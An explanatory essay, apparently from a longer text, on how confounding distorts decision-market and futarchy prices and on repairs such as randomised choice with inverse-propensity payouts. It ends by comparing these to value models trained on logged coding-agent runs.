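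The second stage can undo a confounded first stage if the agent still tries the neglected action. After imitating the recorded successes, the new agent in the running example asks on 38% of tasks. The push toward asking on its own runs is then 0.38 × 0.62 × 0.10 = +0.024, almost as strong as it was at 50%. If training on the recorded runs had continued until the agent asked on only 1% of tasks, the push would be +0.001, and recovery would take far longer. A developer can guard against this by stopping the first stage early and checking that the agent still takes each important action often enough to learn from it. Fresh runs do not correct mistakes in a reward model trained on recorded human preferences, so those mistakes need to be handled separately.

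## Decision markets: how forecasts of outcomes become confounded

A developer who trains on recorded runs has to judge actions that somebody else chose, perhaps for reasons missing from the log. People who bet on the consequences of a decision face the same difficulty in advance. They have to forecast how each option would turn out, but the person who will choose may know something they don't. Researchers have disputed for years whether such bets can guide decisions, and the dispute centers on the difference between P(Y | A) and P(Y | do(A)).

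### Refunded bets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to profit by buying below 70 cents or selling above it. Trading therefore moves the price toward the traders' combined estimate of the probability.

To compare two options, an organiser can run a market for each. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger Dynomight gives the example of a treaty to reduce carbon dioxide emissions. In one market, traders bet on whether emissions will rise over ten years if the treaty becomes law, and they get their money back if it doesn't. In the other, the bets stand only if there is no treaty. Bets on the option not taken are refunded because nobody can observe what would have followed it.

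*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines a decision market as a set of such conditional markets plus a rule for choosing an option based on their prices. The simplest rule picks the option with the highest predicted chance of the desired outcome. The economist Robin Hanson described decision markets in 1999 and soon proposed using them to govern, an idea he called futarchy. Under futarchy, as *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* summarises it, citizens decide democratically what they want and how to measure it, traders bet on which policies would achieve it, and the government adopts the policies that the prices indicate would work best.

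The refund determines what a trader has to forecast. Suppose a contract costs p, pays $1 if outcome Y follows option A, and returns the p if nobody takes A. The buyer's average profit is:

P(A) × [P(Y | A) − p] + P(not A) × 0

The trader's expected profit is zero when p equals P(Y | A). The chance that someone takes A changes how much a trader can expect to win or lose, but not the break-even price. A trader who wants to make money should therefore estimate how often Y occurs when someone takes A, whatever their reason for taking it.

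Suppose traders bet on the coding agent's runs from the running example without seeing how hard each task is. Out of 100 contracts on "success if the agent asks a question", 50 end in a refund, 21 pay $1 and 29 pay nothing, so the break-even price is 21/50, or 42 cents. The contract on "success if it doesn't ask" is worth 68 cents. The two prices reproduce the misleading gap of −26 points, even though every trader priced the contracts correctly.

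### An election with no effect

Anders Huitfeldt (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, constructed a case in which everybody knows that the decision makes no difference and the prices still favour one option. He imagined the 2016 US presidential election as a contest between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush, with voters who want to avoid a nuclear attack by North Korea. A rebellion may overthrow Kim Jong Un before the election. The world is in one of seven equally likely states:

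| Number of states | Kim Jong Un | Election winner | Nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays | Clinton | Yes |
| 1 | Stays | Clinton | No |
| 1 | Stays | Bush | Yes |
| 1 | Stays | Bush | No |
| 1 | Overthrown | Clinton | No |
| 2 | Overthrown | Bush | No |

Changing the winner would not change the last column in any state. If someone imposed a Clinton victory, the chance of an attack would be 2/7, and if someone imposed a Bush victory, it would also be 2/7. But Clinton wins in three of the states, one of which has an attack, while Bush wins in four, one of which has an attack. The conditional probabilities are therefore 1/3 and 1/4, and the contracts are worth 33 cents and 25 cents. A voter who relied on these prices would choose Bush for no reason. (Evidential decision theory, which judges an option by what choosing it would indicate, would recommend the same vote.)

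The confounder is whether Kim stays in power. Clinton wins half the time if Kim stays and a third of the time if he falls, and an attack is possible only if he stays. The adjustment formula removes the resulting difference between the candidates. The chance of an attack is 1/2 for either winner if Kim stays and zero if he falls. Kim stays with probability 4/7, so the adjusted chance of an attack is 1/2 × 4/7 = 2/7 for both.

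One reader of the essay objected that Kim's fate can affect the election only if voters learn of it before they vote. Traders would also know by then, so both contracts would trade at 50 cents if he had survived and at zero if he had fallen. Huitfeldt replied that the problem arises with bets placed earlier, before the event that will influence the decision has happened. The objection is right about prices just before the election, and Hanson's defence of decision markets relies on the same point.

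Real markets are harder to interpret, because nobody has a table of the possible states. Dynomight reports that in 2022, traders using play money put the chance of someone launching a nuclear weapon in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Related prices implied 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thinks the obvious explanation, a clash between NATO and Russian planes, is probably correct. But a declaration would also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and so more likely to take other risks. That alone could produce the same two prices.

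Setting the dates carefully can rule out reverse causation but not confounding. If traders bet on a company's share price conditional on the board firing the chief executive at any time, they may forecast a low price only because boards fire people after the shares have fallen. An organiser can prevent this by asking about a dismissal next month and the share price in two years. But suppose, as Dynomight does, that a billionaire has just bought the company and is rumoured to hate the chief executive and want to ruin the business out of spite. A dismissal would confirm the rumour, so traders would forecast a low share price conditional on it even if the chief executive is terrible.

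Marginal Revolution's *From prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* (2026) uses ordinary, unconditional prices to estimate that a Democratic candidate named Platner was lowering his party's chance of winning by about 10 percentage points, compared with an unknown replacement. As in the example of the random reminder, the method divides the change in the party's chance of winning by the change in the chance that he drops out. It needs the same assumption, that the news behind both changes affected the party's chances only through his chance of leaving. The post states this assumption and suggests trading the two conditional contracts instead. That would measure the conditional probabilities more precisely, but it wouldn't remove confounding by a common cause. If a scandal might both drive him out and hurt the party, the price conditional on his leaving would include the damage from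 the scandal.

### Putting the market in charge

Huitfeldt proposed that the government commit to following the prices, whatever happens, and to reversing all trades on the option not chosen. The rebellion in North Korea could then affect the choice of president only by moving the prices. He thought this would give the right answer in theory.

Dynomight argues that it would not, because prices respond to information about the outcome. Suppose a website's owner uses a market to help decide which banned commenters to readmit. He reads an appeal only if the price of "readmitted if he reads it" ends above 25 cents, and otherwise everyone gets a refund. The price is now 30 cents, but one trader thinks the true chance is 20%. If she is right, other traders will probably come to agree, the price will fall below 25 cents, and she will get a refund instead of a profit. If she is wrong, the price will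 probably stay up, and she will lose. She therefore has little reason to bet, and without bets from pessimists like her, the price stays too high.

In 2025 Dynomight gave a sharper version, which Hanson quotes and answers in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Everybody knows that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Traders bet on each coin landing heads. The organiser flips the coin with the higher final price and refunds bets on the other. The aim is to get heads, and nobody yet knows which version coin B is, so coin A is the better choice by one percentage point.

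Now suppose the truth about coin B may come out before the market closes. If it is the heads version, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it, and buyers will win. If it is the tails version, its price will collapse and buyers will get their money back. Let q be the chance of a refund if the coin proves bad, and assume that the organiser always flips a good one. Out of all the buyer's possible cases, 59% win, 41% × q end in a refund, and the rest lose. The buyer breaks even when the price equals the share of wins among the bets that stand:

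price of B = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41q)

| Chance of a refund if coin B is bad (q) | Break-even price of coin B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 59 cents |
| 4.1% | 60 cents |
| 50% | 74 cents |
| 84% | 90 cents |
| 100% | $1 |

A refund chance of just over 4% is enough to put coin B above coin A. The confounder is coin B's true nature, which determines how it lands and, once people learn it, whether the organiser flips it. Coin B's nature still affects the decision if the organiser commits to following the prices, because what people learn about the coin changes the prices.

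### A test with play money

Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money prediction site Manifold, turned this thought experiment into a market. He kept Dynomight's numbers and promised to reveal the nature of coin B 24 hours before trading closed. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders soon pushed coin B's price up to 90 cents, although its undistorted value was 59. Another user set up derivative markets on both coins to try to close the gap, but it remained.

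By the formula, a price of 90 cents gives a q of 84%, meaning that traders priced the coin as though a buyer had that chance of a refund if it turned out to be the tails version. Because the reveal was guaranteed, q should have been close to 100%. Perhaps traders suspected that someone would bid up the price of a worthless coin as a prank, or perhaps the last 10 cents weren't worth tying up play money for. The calculation also assumes that buyers at 90 cents expected to break even exactly, so the 84% is an interpretation of the price rather than a measurement of anyone's beliefs.

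The test shows that traders respond to the prospect of a refund, and that the response can be large. But it was a single market with a reveal built into its rules, so it can't be used to estimate how often real decisions resemble it. The inflated price did no harm here, because everybody knew what coin B was by the close and the final prices pointed to the right coin in either case. Someone who waits for the reveal and then picks the better coin gets heads 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60 = 84% of the time.

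Dynomight accepted that the closing prices were right and proposed a variant in which they would be wrong. Each day the organiser draws a random number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends the market, a 2 reveals the nature of coin B, and any other number changes nothing. A 1 and a 2 are equally likely to come up first, so q is 50% and coin B trades at 74 cents. If the market ends before the reveal, the organiser flips the worse coin.

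With these numbers the mistake lowers the chance of heads by one percentage point, but the loss could be much larger. Under the same rules, a trick coin with a 45% chance of being the heads version would trade at 0.45 / (1 − 0.55 × 0.5) = 62 cents, so the organiser would pick it over a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

The newsletter that reported the test compares it to gerrymandering, an abuse of a system that usually works. It objects that real decision makers almost never know the odds exactly, that information rarely arrives on a fixed date before the choice, and that a decision need not follow automatically from a single market but could depend on the average of several markets, or on a council that has pledged to decide only from such markets. However, the distortion doesn't require exact odds, only an uncertain option and traders who expect someone to learn more about it. The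 random variant shows that it doesn't require a fixed date either. A council that follows the prices would also reject a coin whose price had collapsed, so the coin's buyers would get refunds in the same way. How often important news arrives between the bets and the decision is a fair question that Bailey's test wasn't designed to answer.

A later Manifold experiment had a better result for futarchy but is hardly evidence for it. Manifold played a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles. In each round, traders bet on whether Manifold would win the match if it played rock, if it played paper, and if it played scissors. Manifold played the move with the highest price and refunded the other bets. It won 4–3, but a player who picked moves at random would win such a match half the time.

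### Ford's feature markets

Ford has used prediction markets for product decisions. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) describes how employees in marketing, engineering and vehicle design traded contracts on possible car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner. Each contract paid off if the feature reached a set level of interest in a focus group at a stated price. According to InternetNews' *Ford taps cloud based prediction market*, Ford abandoned the vacuum after tepid interest in the market and a Ford-specific bike carrier after very little trading.

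Contracts trading below about 70 cents paid off far less often than their prices implied. Features with mixed support among employees apparently never reached the required level in the focus groups, while the prices of the most popular features were more accurate. Refunds would produce this pattern. If Ford was likely to drop a doubtful feature before testing it, a trader could pay an inflated price for the contract with little risk, because the money would probably be refunded.

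But Ford eventually showed every feature to a focus group, so it never refunded a bet. Something else must have raised the prices of weak features, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz point to employees' optimism. The software started every contract at 50 cents, which could also have kept prices high, but the pattern was similar after the first 25, 50 or 100 trades. The data cover only 15 days, and the abstract of the published version (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) reports an optimism bias at Google but no longer mentions one at Ford. At most, the Ford markets show that employees can badly overprice doubtful options. If the same pattern appeared in a market with refunds, researchers would have to rule out ordinary optimism before attributing it to the refunds.

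### Price, information, decision

Hanson had discussed the problem long before these tests and calls it decision selection bias. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he argues that the distortion occurs only if information may arrive after traders set the prices and someone then uses that information to decide.

His usual example is a board deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive. Suppose the shares would be worth $60 under a replacement. Under the present chief executive they would be worth either $100 or $10, with equal probability, so $55 on average. The traders know only this, and on their information the board should dismiss him. But the directors will learn which value is correct before they decide, and will keep him only if it is $100. The price conditional on keeping him is therefore $100, and the price conditional on dismissing him is $60. An outsider who took these prices as advice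 would wrongly conclude that the board should keep him.

In *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002, Hanson drew this situation as an oval of equally likely share values, with one axis for each option. He also drew other ovals, in most of which the better option still has the higher price, and concluded that the problem "seems uncommon". *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, repeats the point and says that he designed the example as a worst case. The drawings make it plausible that prices often rank the options correctly even if the prices themselves are wrong, but the distributions are hypothetical and not a sample of real decisions.

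Hanson's main remedies all keep information from arriving between the price and the decision:

- Let directors, officials and their advisers trade, so that what they know enters the prices first.
- Announce the decision just before making it, so that traders don't fear that it will depend on later news. *Decision Selection Bias* adds that the organiser should measure prices over a short, known period and pay more for information just before it starts.
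- If nobody knows when the decision will come, hold a separate market just before each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options.

The last of these is his answer to Dynomight's random variant, and the arithmetic supports it. In a market held immediately before a decision, nothing more can be learned about coin B, so q is zero and coin B trades at 59 cents, below coin A at 60. A contract on "wait" pays $1 if the coin that the organiser eventually flips lands heads. Its price includes the value of possibly learning more, which had previously inflated coin B's price. The contract is worth 84 cents if the reveal is certain to come first, and 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 72 cents if there is a 50% chance that the game ends before the reveal. Both values are above 60 cents, so the prices would correctly favour waiting.

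These conditions closely resemble Schulte and Poupart's lemma that conditional probabilities are causal if the learner knows everything that drove the choice. Hanson says that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices lack. Traders who bet before the news are like the hockey coach who doesn't know about the injuries. In the running example, Hanson's remedies amount to opening the market once traders have seen the task. On a hard task, "success if the agent asks" would then trade at 30 cents and "success if it doesn't" at 20, matching the true difference of 10 points.

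It is less certain whether organisations can meet the conditions. Letting insiders trade helps only if their bets reflect what they know, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that they don't always. In Google's internal markets, members of a project's team and their friends made about 10% of the trades on that project. They leaned toward optimistic bets and made no systematic profit. Other well-informed employees traded against them and pushed prices back, but when a board deliberates in private, there may be no second group of insiders to do this.

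### What remains in dispute

Hanson agrees that both of Dynomight's coin examples produce badly biased prices and that it would be a mistake to base a decision on those prices without correcting them. Dynomight agrees that the final prices in Bailey's market were sound. Hanson calls the flaw minor and Dynomight calls it fundamental because they disagree about how often an organiser can control the order of events, which no survey of real decisions has settled.

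They also differ over information that is already in the market but divided among the traders. Even if no outside news arrives, each trader may expect the others to know more, and the final price will reflect what those others know. For an early bidder, later bids from better-informed traders are new information that arrives before the decision.

Defenders of futarchy reasonably reply that a trader can safely overpay for an option only while it is unlikely to win, because only then is a refund likely. Suppose a trader believes that a coin has a 40% chance of heads, and the organiser will flip it if its price closes above 50 cents. Five minutes before the close, she accidentally bids the price up from 40 to 51 cents. She should sell, because she knows that the price rose because of her own bid and not because somebody found out that the coin is good. Bids that would trigger an option are therefore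 not distorted in this way, and an option should reach the top only if somebody believes that it belongs there. On this view, the prices of unlikely options are unreliable, but the market still chooses well.

The reply is correct if no new information can come out after the bid, but in the coin examples it can. In Bailey's market, coin B was already leading at 90 cents, but buyers still had good reason to pay more than 59 cents because the reveal could still bring it down and earn them a refund. In the random variant, coin B leads at 74 cents until the market ends or the reveal comes.

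A harder case involves no outside news. Suppose option A has a known 60% chance of success, while option B's chance is equally likely to be 80% or 30%, which averages 55%. There is also an even chance that somebody in the market knows which it is and will move the price to match. An ordinary buyer of B faces four equally likely cases and gets a refund only if B is bad and somebody knows it. In the other three, B's average chance of success is (80 + 80 + 30)/3 = 63%. The buyer will therefore pay up to 63 cents for B, more than for A, and if nobody knows B's true chance, the market will pick B despite its lower average chance of success.

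This corrects itself if informed traders act promptly. An informed trader would have moved the price to 80 or 30 cents, so if it is still at 63 shortly before the close, ordinary traders can infer that nobody is informed. They would then value B at 55 cents and sell. But an informed trader may prefer to wait until the last moment, and then the others can't learn anything from a steady price. Dynomight accepts that the last bidder has a reason to be honest, but worries that everyone would therefore try to bid last.

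*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* (2026) argues that the distortion is worst when individual estimates are noisy and scattered, which is when a market should be most useful for combining them. It also argues that no payout rule can reward traders for causal knowledge and still let the decision use that knowledge. Hanson and Dynomight agree that one way to get causal prices is to choose the option at random at least some of the time and let the bets stand only when the choice was random.

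## Letting forecasts choose the action: repairs and their costs

Hanson's remedies keep news from arriving between the pricing and the decision, which an organiser can't always do. The alternative is to pay traders differently. Some payment schemes give causal forecasts even when news comes late, but most of them require the organiser to sometimes choose an option forecast to do worse.

### A limit on payout rules

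Dynomight considered a market on whether a bent coin will land heads, where the coin is flipped only if the closing price reaches some threshold. He proved that no payout formula makes traders in this market always bid their true estimate of the chance of heads. A trader pays x for a contract, the market closes at price y, and the outcome z is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the coin is flipped, the payout can be any formula f(x, y, z). If it isn't, the trader gets x back.

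The proof compares two traders who disagree only about what would happen in the cancelled cases. Both think there is a 50% chance that the price will close above the threshold, and that the coin would then land heads 70% of the time. If the price closes below the threshold, one thinks the coin would have landed heads 10% of the time and the other thinks 40%. Their overall estimates are therefore 40% and 55%. But both get a refund in the cancelled cases, so every possible bid has the same expected payout for each of them. They will therefore bid the same amount, which can't equal both 40 and 55 cents.

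The two traders have to agree on the full joint distribution of price and outcome in the cases where the bet stands. Dynomight's original version required them to agree only on the average outcome, and he corrected it after a reader pointed out that a payout formula could depend on more than the average. The same proof works if the threshold is the price of a rival option instead of a fixed number.

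There are still ways around the theorem. It assumes that a low price guarantees cancellation, so it doesn't cover an organiser who might take any option whatever its price. It also assumes that the payout depends only on the stake, the closing price and the outcome, so it doesn't cover a scheme that pays for something else. Finally, it concerns the accuracy of bids, not their order, and one reader pointed out that an organiser only needs the best option to have the highest price. But the order can be wrong too, as it is when the trick coin outprices a better one.

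### A profitable lie

In Dynomight's theorem, the trader takes the decision as given. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that a forecaster may also want to change it. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will build either a solar plant or a wind farm, whichever has the better forecast. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to forecast agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3.

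The company pays experts with a scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest average score to a forecaster who reports what they believe. Each expert earns the score of their own forecast minus the score of the one before, so the company pays only for improvements. If this expert is honest, the company builds the wind farm and the expert earns nothing, because they haven't improved the wind forecast and nobody will find out how solar would have done. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but falsely says that wind is hopeless, the company builds the solar plant, which is the worse choice, and the expert earns 2/9 of a point on average for the correction.

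The lie about wind costs nothing because the company never tests the claim. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* calls such manipulation costless after the fact because behavior in a void market has no financial consequences.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) states Othman and Sandholm's result on the condition that the scoring rule is symmetric, meaning that it treats all outcomes alike, so an accurate forecast of failure earns as much as an equally accurate forecast of success. A company could instead ask one expert which plant to build and pay the expert a share of the profit. Chen and colleagues show that payments of this general kind can get an honest recommendation, which the company can then always follow. But this works for a single expert, whereas a market is meant to combine the knowledge of many.

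### Dividing the payout by the chance of choice

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, found a repair that works for any number of experts. The organiser gives every option some chance, draws the decision at random using those chances, and divides each expert's score by the chance of the option that came up. If option a has chance d(a), the expected score is:

Σ d(a) × [expected score on a] / d(a) = Σ [expected score on a], summed over options

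The chances cancel. An expert expects the same score as in separate markets that all pay out, so there is no reason to influence the decision. Suppose the company builds the plant with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. The expert's average earnings are then:

| Company's rule | Honest forecast | Calling wind hopeless |
|---|---|---|
| Always build the favourite | 0 | +0.22 |
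| Build the favourite 90% of the time | +0.02 | +0.17 |
| Same, with scores divided by the chance | +0.22 | −0.10 |

The random choice isn't enough without the division. With both, lying about wind lowers the expert's score by 0.32 points on average, because the company may still build the wind farm and would then multiply the expert's bad score by ten.

The division is inverse propensity weighting, the same method used earlier to correct the recorded runs. *Securities Based Decision Markets* shows the match most clearly, because it turns the scheme into contracts that people can trade. Traders pay up front for contracts on every option and get no refunds. If the organiser takes an option that had chance d of being chosen and the outcome occurs, each contract on that option pays 1/d dollars.

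Suppose a trader who can't see difficulty buys one contract on "success if the agent asks" for each of the 2,000 coding tasks in the running example. The agent asks on 20% of easy tasks, so each of the 180 successes there pays $5. It asks on 80% of hard tasks, so each of the 240 successes there pays $1.25. The payouts total $900 + $300 = $1,200, or 60 cents per contract. "Success if it doesn't ask" pays $800 + $200 = $1,000, or 50 cents per contract. With refunds, the same contracts were worth 42 and 68 cents.

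Late news does no harm under this rule as long as it affects the decision only through prices. A trick coin with a 59% chance of being the heads version would trade at 59 cents, because good news makes the organiser more likely to flip it and reduces the payout in the same proportion. Traders don't need to know each option's chance of being chosen, but they do need to trust that every option has one and that the organiser will use it.

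Chen and colleagues prove that every scheme of this kind needs the random choice, using an argument much like Dynomight's. If an option has no chance of being chosen, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same score from any given forecast, so no scoring rule can make both of them prefer to report their true beliefs. The paper's guarantee covers each forecast only by itself, so an expert who forecasts several times might still mislead others early on and profit from correcting them later. The guarantee also assumes that experts care only about their average score and have no stake in the decision outside the market.

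### What the random choice costs

In the running example, an agent that should always ask but skips the question 5% of the time lowers its success rate by only half a percentage point. For a company choosing a chief executive, a 5% chance of appointing the wrong one is much less acceptable, and people may not believe that the board would go through with it. Chen and colleagues admit this problem in their own example, in which a manager hires one of two developers. A manager who has just learned which developer is slower will not want to hire that developer because of a random draw.

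Making the bad choice rarer makes the payouts larger. A contract on an option with a 5% chance pays $20, and one on an option with a 0.1% chance pays $1,000. The organiser's largest possible loss therefore grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Chen and colleagues derive a rule for setting the chances from this. If the worst payout per option is $1,000 before dividing by the option's chance, and the budget is $20,000, each option needs a chance of at least 5%. The favourite can then have at most a 95% chance if there are two options, or 55% if there are ten.

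The scheme suits decisions that the organiser would be willing to make at random anyway. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project in which people bet on whether thousands of social science findings would hold up if other researchers repeated the studies. The wider programme could repeat only about 100 studies with new experiments and 150 with other existing data. The project divides payouts by each study's chance of selection, and the simplest rule gives every study a 5% chance. Nobody has to take a bad option, since most of the studies would have gone unchecked anyway.

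### Forecasting a signal instead of the outcome

An organiser can also pay forecasters for predicting something she will see whatever she decides. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, describe a company choosing between two product lines. The company has a private signal about one of them, such as a small customer survey, and several experts have signals of their own. The experts forecast the company's signal. The company scores their forecasts against the signal, combines the two, and always picks whichever product then looks better.

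Suppose each product is equally likely to succeed or fail, and each signal is right two thirds of the time. One expert has good news about product 1, another has good news about product 2, and the company's own signal about product 1 is bad. The two signals about product 1 cancel, so its chance of success is 50%. Product 2 has a 67% chance, and the company picks it. The first expert loses a little, because the forecast about product 1 moved away from the company's signal, and the second earns nothing this time. Neither payment depends on which product the company chose. (An expert with good news should give a 56% chance that the company's signal is also good. Wang and Pfeiffer's worked example has 67%, which is the product's chance of success.)

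They tested this with three simulated experts that learned by policy gradient. After about 5 million rounds, the company's choices were as good as those calculated from every signal.

This removes the need to take bad options but requires stronger assumptions. The signals must be independent once the outcome is fixed, and the experts must not learn the company's signal. A company without a signal can get one from an adviser who receives a share of the profit, or from two people it pays for agreeing with each other and penalizes for agreeing blindly. It must then prevent these sources from colluding with the forecasters.

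Even then, experts earn nothing for knowledge that the signal can't reflect. If the signal is a customer survey, an engineer who knows that product 1 will break after a year has no reason to mention it. The organiser also needs to know how the signal relates to success. If she learns this from past decisions that other people made, her estimate can again be confounded.

Liu and colleagues use a related method for studies that nobody will repeat. They score forecasts against an imperfect substitute for the truth and correct for the substitute's error rates, which they estimate from everyone's forecasts. In *Carroll Mechanisms*, Brown and McCormick (2026) concluded that newer markets that pay out without an observed outcome are truthful only if all traders start with the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned.

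### The Bronze Bull

In the examples so far, some fact outside the market influenced both the decision and the outcome. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, from January 2026, argues that a market can create a link between the two by itself. Its main example is a proposal to build a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. Everybody knows the statue would be a slight waste of money, but traders think a market would approve it only if the economy were strong, so approval would be good news about the economy.

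Suppose national welfare will be 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, with equal probability, and the statue lowers welfare by 5 in either case. Suppose the market approves the statue in 70% of good times and 30% of bad times. Then "welfare if approved" is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 − 5 = 80, and "welfare if rejected" is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65, so the market approves the statue even though it only lowers welfare. The same reasoning can make the market reject a useful bailout, because approving one would suggest that a crisis is coming.

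The essay calls the traders' belief a superstition. If they had believed instead that only a desperate country builds bronze bulls, the prices would have favoured rejecting the statue. The essay argues that the belief sustains itself because it is useful to people with private information. A trader who expects bad times can put all her money on the option that bad times make likely, instead of splitting it between the two options. Anyone who bets only on the statue's real effect will lose money.

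The essay's mathematical model assumes the link between approval and good times rather than deriving it from trading, and that link could undermine itself. If the prices settle at 80 and 65, approval is certain, so it is no longer evidence about the economy. The statue then gives average welfare of 70, and rejecting it would give 75. A trader who sees this could bid "rejected" up to 71, get the statue rejected, and hold contracts worth 75 on average. She will hesitate only if she fears that rejection might win because others know something bad about the economy. That fear is reasonable when knowledge is scattered among many traders. The example therefore shows that futarchy could go wrong in this way but doesn't establish that it usually would.

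The essay then considers randomising a share e of the decisions by coin flip while all bets on the chosen option stand. If the market would approve the statue in a fraction a of good times, the fraction actually approved becomes (1 − e)a + e/2. The gap in approval rates between good and bad times shrinks only to (1 − e) of its original size. With e at 5%, approval rates of 70% and 30% become 69% and 31%, and approval is still worth 14 more than rejection, down from 15. The organiser would have to randomise more than 75% of decisions before the prices favoured rejecting the statue.

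This is correct only because every bet counts equally. Nearly all the bets that stand come from decisions that followed the market, so the few from random decisions hardly affect the average. If the organiser also divides each payout by the probability of choosing that option, as Chen and colleagues propose, the contracts are worth 70 and 75 for any e above zero. Their theorem therefore contradicts the essay's claim that no payout structure can reward causal knowledge while also letting the decision use it. The drawback is that some payouts become very large. With e at 5%, the less favoured option has a 2.5% chance of being chosen, so its contracts pay 40 times the usual amount.

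### Can manipulation pay 160 times over?

The essay also considers letting bets stand only when the choice was random, which Hanson and Dynomight agree gives causal prices. Suppose the organiser randomises 1% of decisions and refunds the bets on the rest, but still uses the prices of the refunded bets as advice. Nothing that happens in the refunded cases affects a trader's profit, so the essay is wrong to infer that traders would go back to conditional estimates once decision makers use the prices.

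Its objection about manipulation is stronger. A bad contractor, Pork Inc., competes with a good one for a government contract worth B. Officials follow the higher price 80% of the time in the 99% of cases that aren't random. Pork can push its own price up, and it loses money only if the case is random and the coin picks Pork, which happens 0.5% of the time. If it would then lose L, its expected gain is:

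0.99 × 0.8 × B − 0.005 × L

This is positive until L reaches 158 times B, which the essay rounds to 160.

The arithmetic is right, but the figure is too high for the case it describes. If officials ignore the prices 20% of the time and then pick the other contractor, Pork would have won some of those cases without cheating. Manipulation raises Pork's chance of winning from about 20% to 79%, so the limit is 119 times B. The formula also treats the whole contract as profit. If Pork would keep 10% of it after doing the work, the limit is about 12 times B, which is still far too high for a safe system.

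Pork's bets stand 0.5% of the time, so with payout weights the organiser multiplies gains and losses by 200, and a loss of L costs Pork L on average. On the essay's assumptions, this lowers the limit from 158 times B to 0.8 times B. People who bet against Pork also expect to gain the full amount, whereas without the weights they would tie up their money for a 0.5% chance of profit.

Someone has to guarantee those larger payments. One suggestion in the discussion under *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* (EDT is evidential decision theory) is to let 0.1% of markets stand, with 1,000 times the stakes, and insure the payments. This should cost little more than an ordinary market because the risks are unrelated. Another suggestion is to run 1,000 markets on different questions and cancel all but one at random, so that traders could use the same money in all of them.

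Even with weights, Pork will cheat if the contract is worth more to it than the expected loss, and Chen and colleagues explicitly leave such outside interests out of their analysis. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* gives examples for organisations whose markets approve a proposal if it would raise the price of the organisation's token. Random settlement helps with one of them, in which somebody proposes a $600,000 advertising campaign before a key detail is known. The campaign is worth $1.2 million if a major exchange joins in, which has a 20% chance, and $100,000 otherwise, so it loses $280,000 on average. If it is proposed early, the price mainly reflects the good case, because the market is more likely to approve the campaign in that case.

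This repair does not help with threats. In another example, a supplier wants a $500,000 grant for services worth $100,000 and threatens to do greater damage if the market rejects the grant. Approval really would cause a better result than rejection, so even a perfect causal estimate favours paying. The harm comes from a rule that rewards threats. The post suggests having human reviewers screen proposals, but notes that they could abuse that power.

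### From market prices to value models

A value model is a network that predicts how likely a run is to succeed if the agent takes a given action. A developer can use it to pick the best of several possible actions, or to reward actions without waiting for the outcome. If the model learned from past choices, it stands where the market price stood. The papers on decision markets don't make this comparison for models that learn from logs, so it is an inference from the fact that the arithmetic is the same:

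| Decision market | Value model |
|---|---|
| Price of the contract on an option | Predicted success rate of an action |
| Refund if nobody takes the option | No training example for an action not taken |
| News that arrives after the price and before the decision | Facts that the earlier agent saw and the model doesn't |
| The organiser takes the option with the highest price | The agent takes, or the trainer rewards, the action with the highest prediction |
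| Payout divided by the chance of choice | Training example weighted by 1/propensity |

The refund is the closest match. Suppose training reduces the squared error of the model's prediction v for action A. Only runs that contain A can change v, so the average adjustment is proportional to:

P(A) × [P(Y | A) − v] + P(not A) × 0

This is the formula for a trader's expected profit, with the prediction in place of the price. The prediction and the price both settle at P(Y | A). A value model trained on the running example's 2,000 runs without difficulty as an input will therefore predict 42% for asking and 68% for not asking, and an agent that follows these predictions will never ask.

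Such an error can also sustain itself, like the belief about the bronze bull. Once the agent stops asking, it succeeds on 50% of tasks, and new training data lowers the prediction for not asking from 68% to 50%. The prediction for asking stays at 42% because no new runs include a question. The agent therefore still never asks, although asking would succeed 60% of the time. The model's predictions look accurate for everything the agent does.

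Having the agent ask at random on 5% of tasks would reveal the mistake. But if the trainer adds the new runs to the old ones, asking gets the higher prediction only after about 20,000 new runs, because the 1,000 confounded runs with a question lower its prediction. Dropping the old runs, or weighting them by their recorded propensities, removes that error immediately and leaves only ordinary noise.

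The comparison with traders does not extend to motives. A trader wants to make money and will influence the decision if that is profitable. For a value model that learns by reducing its error on a fixed set of runs, changing which action somebody takes would not reduce that error, so Othman and Sandholm's profitable lie has no counterpart there. The confounding remains because it does not depend on a motive.

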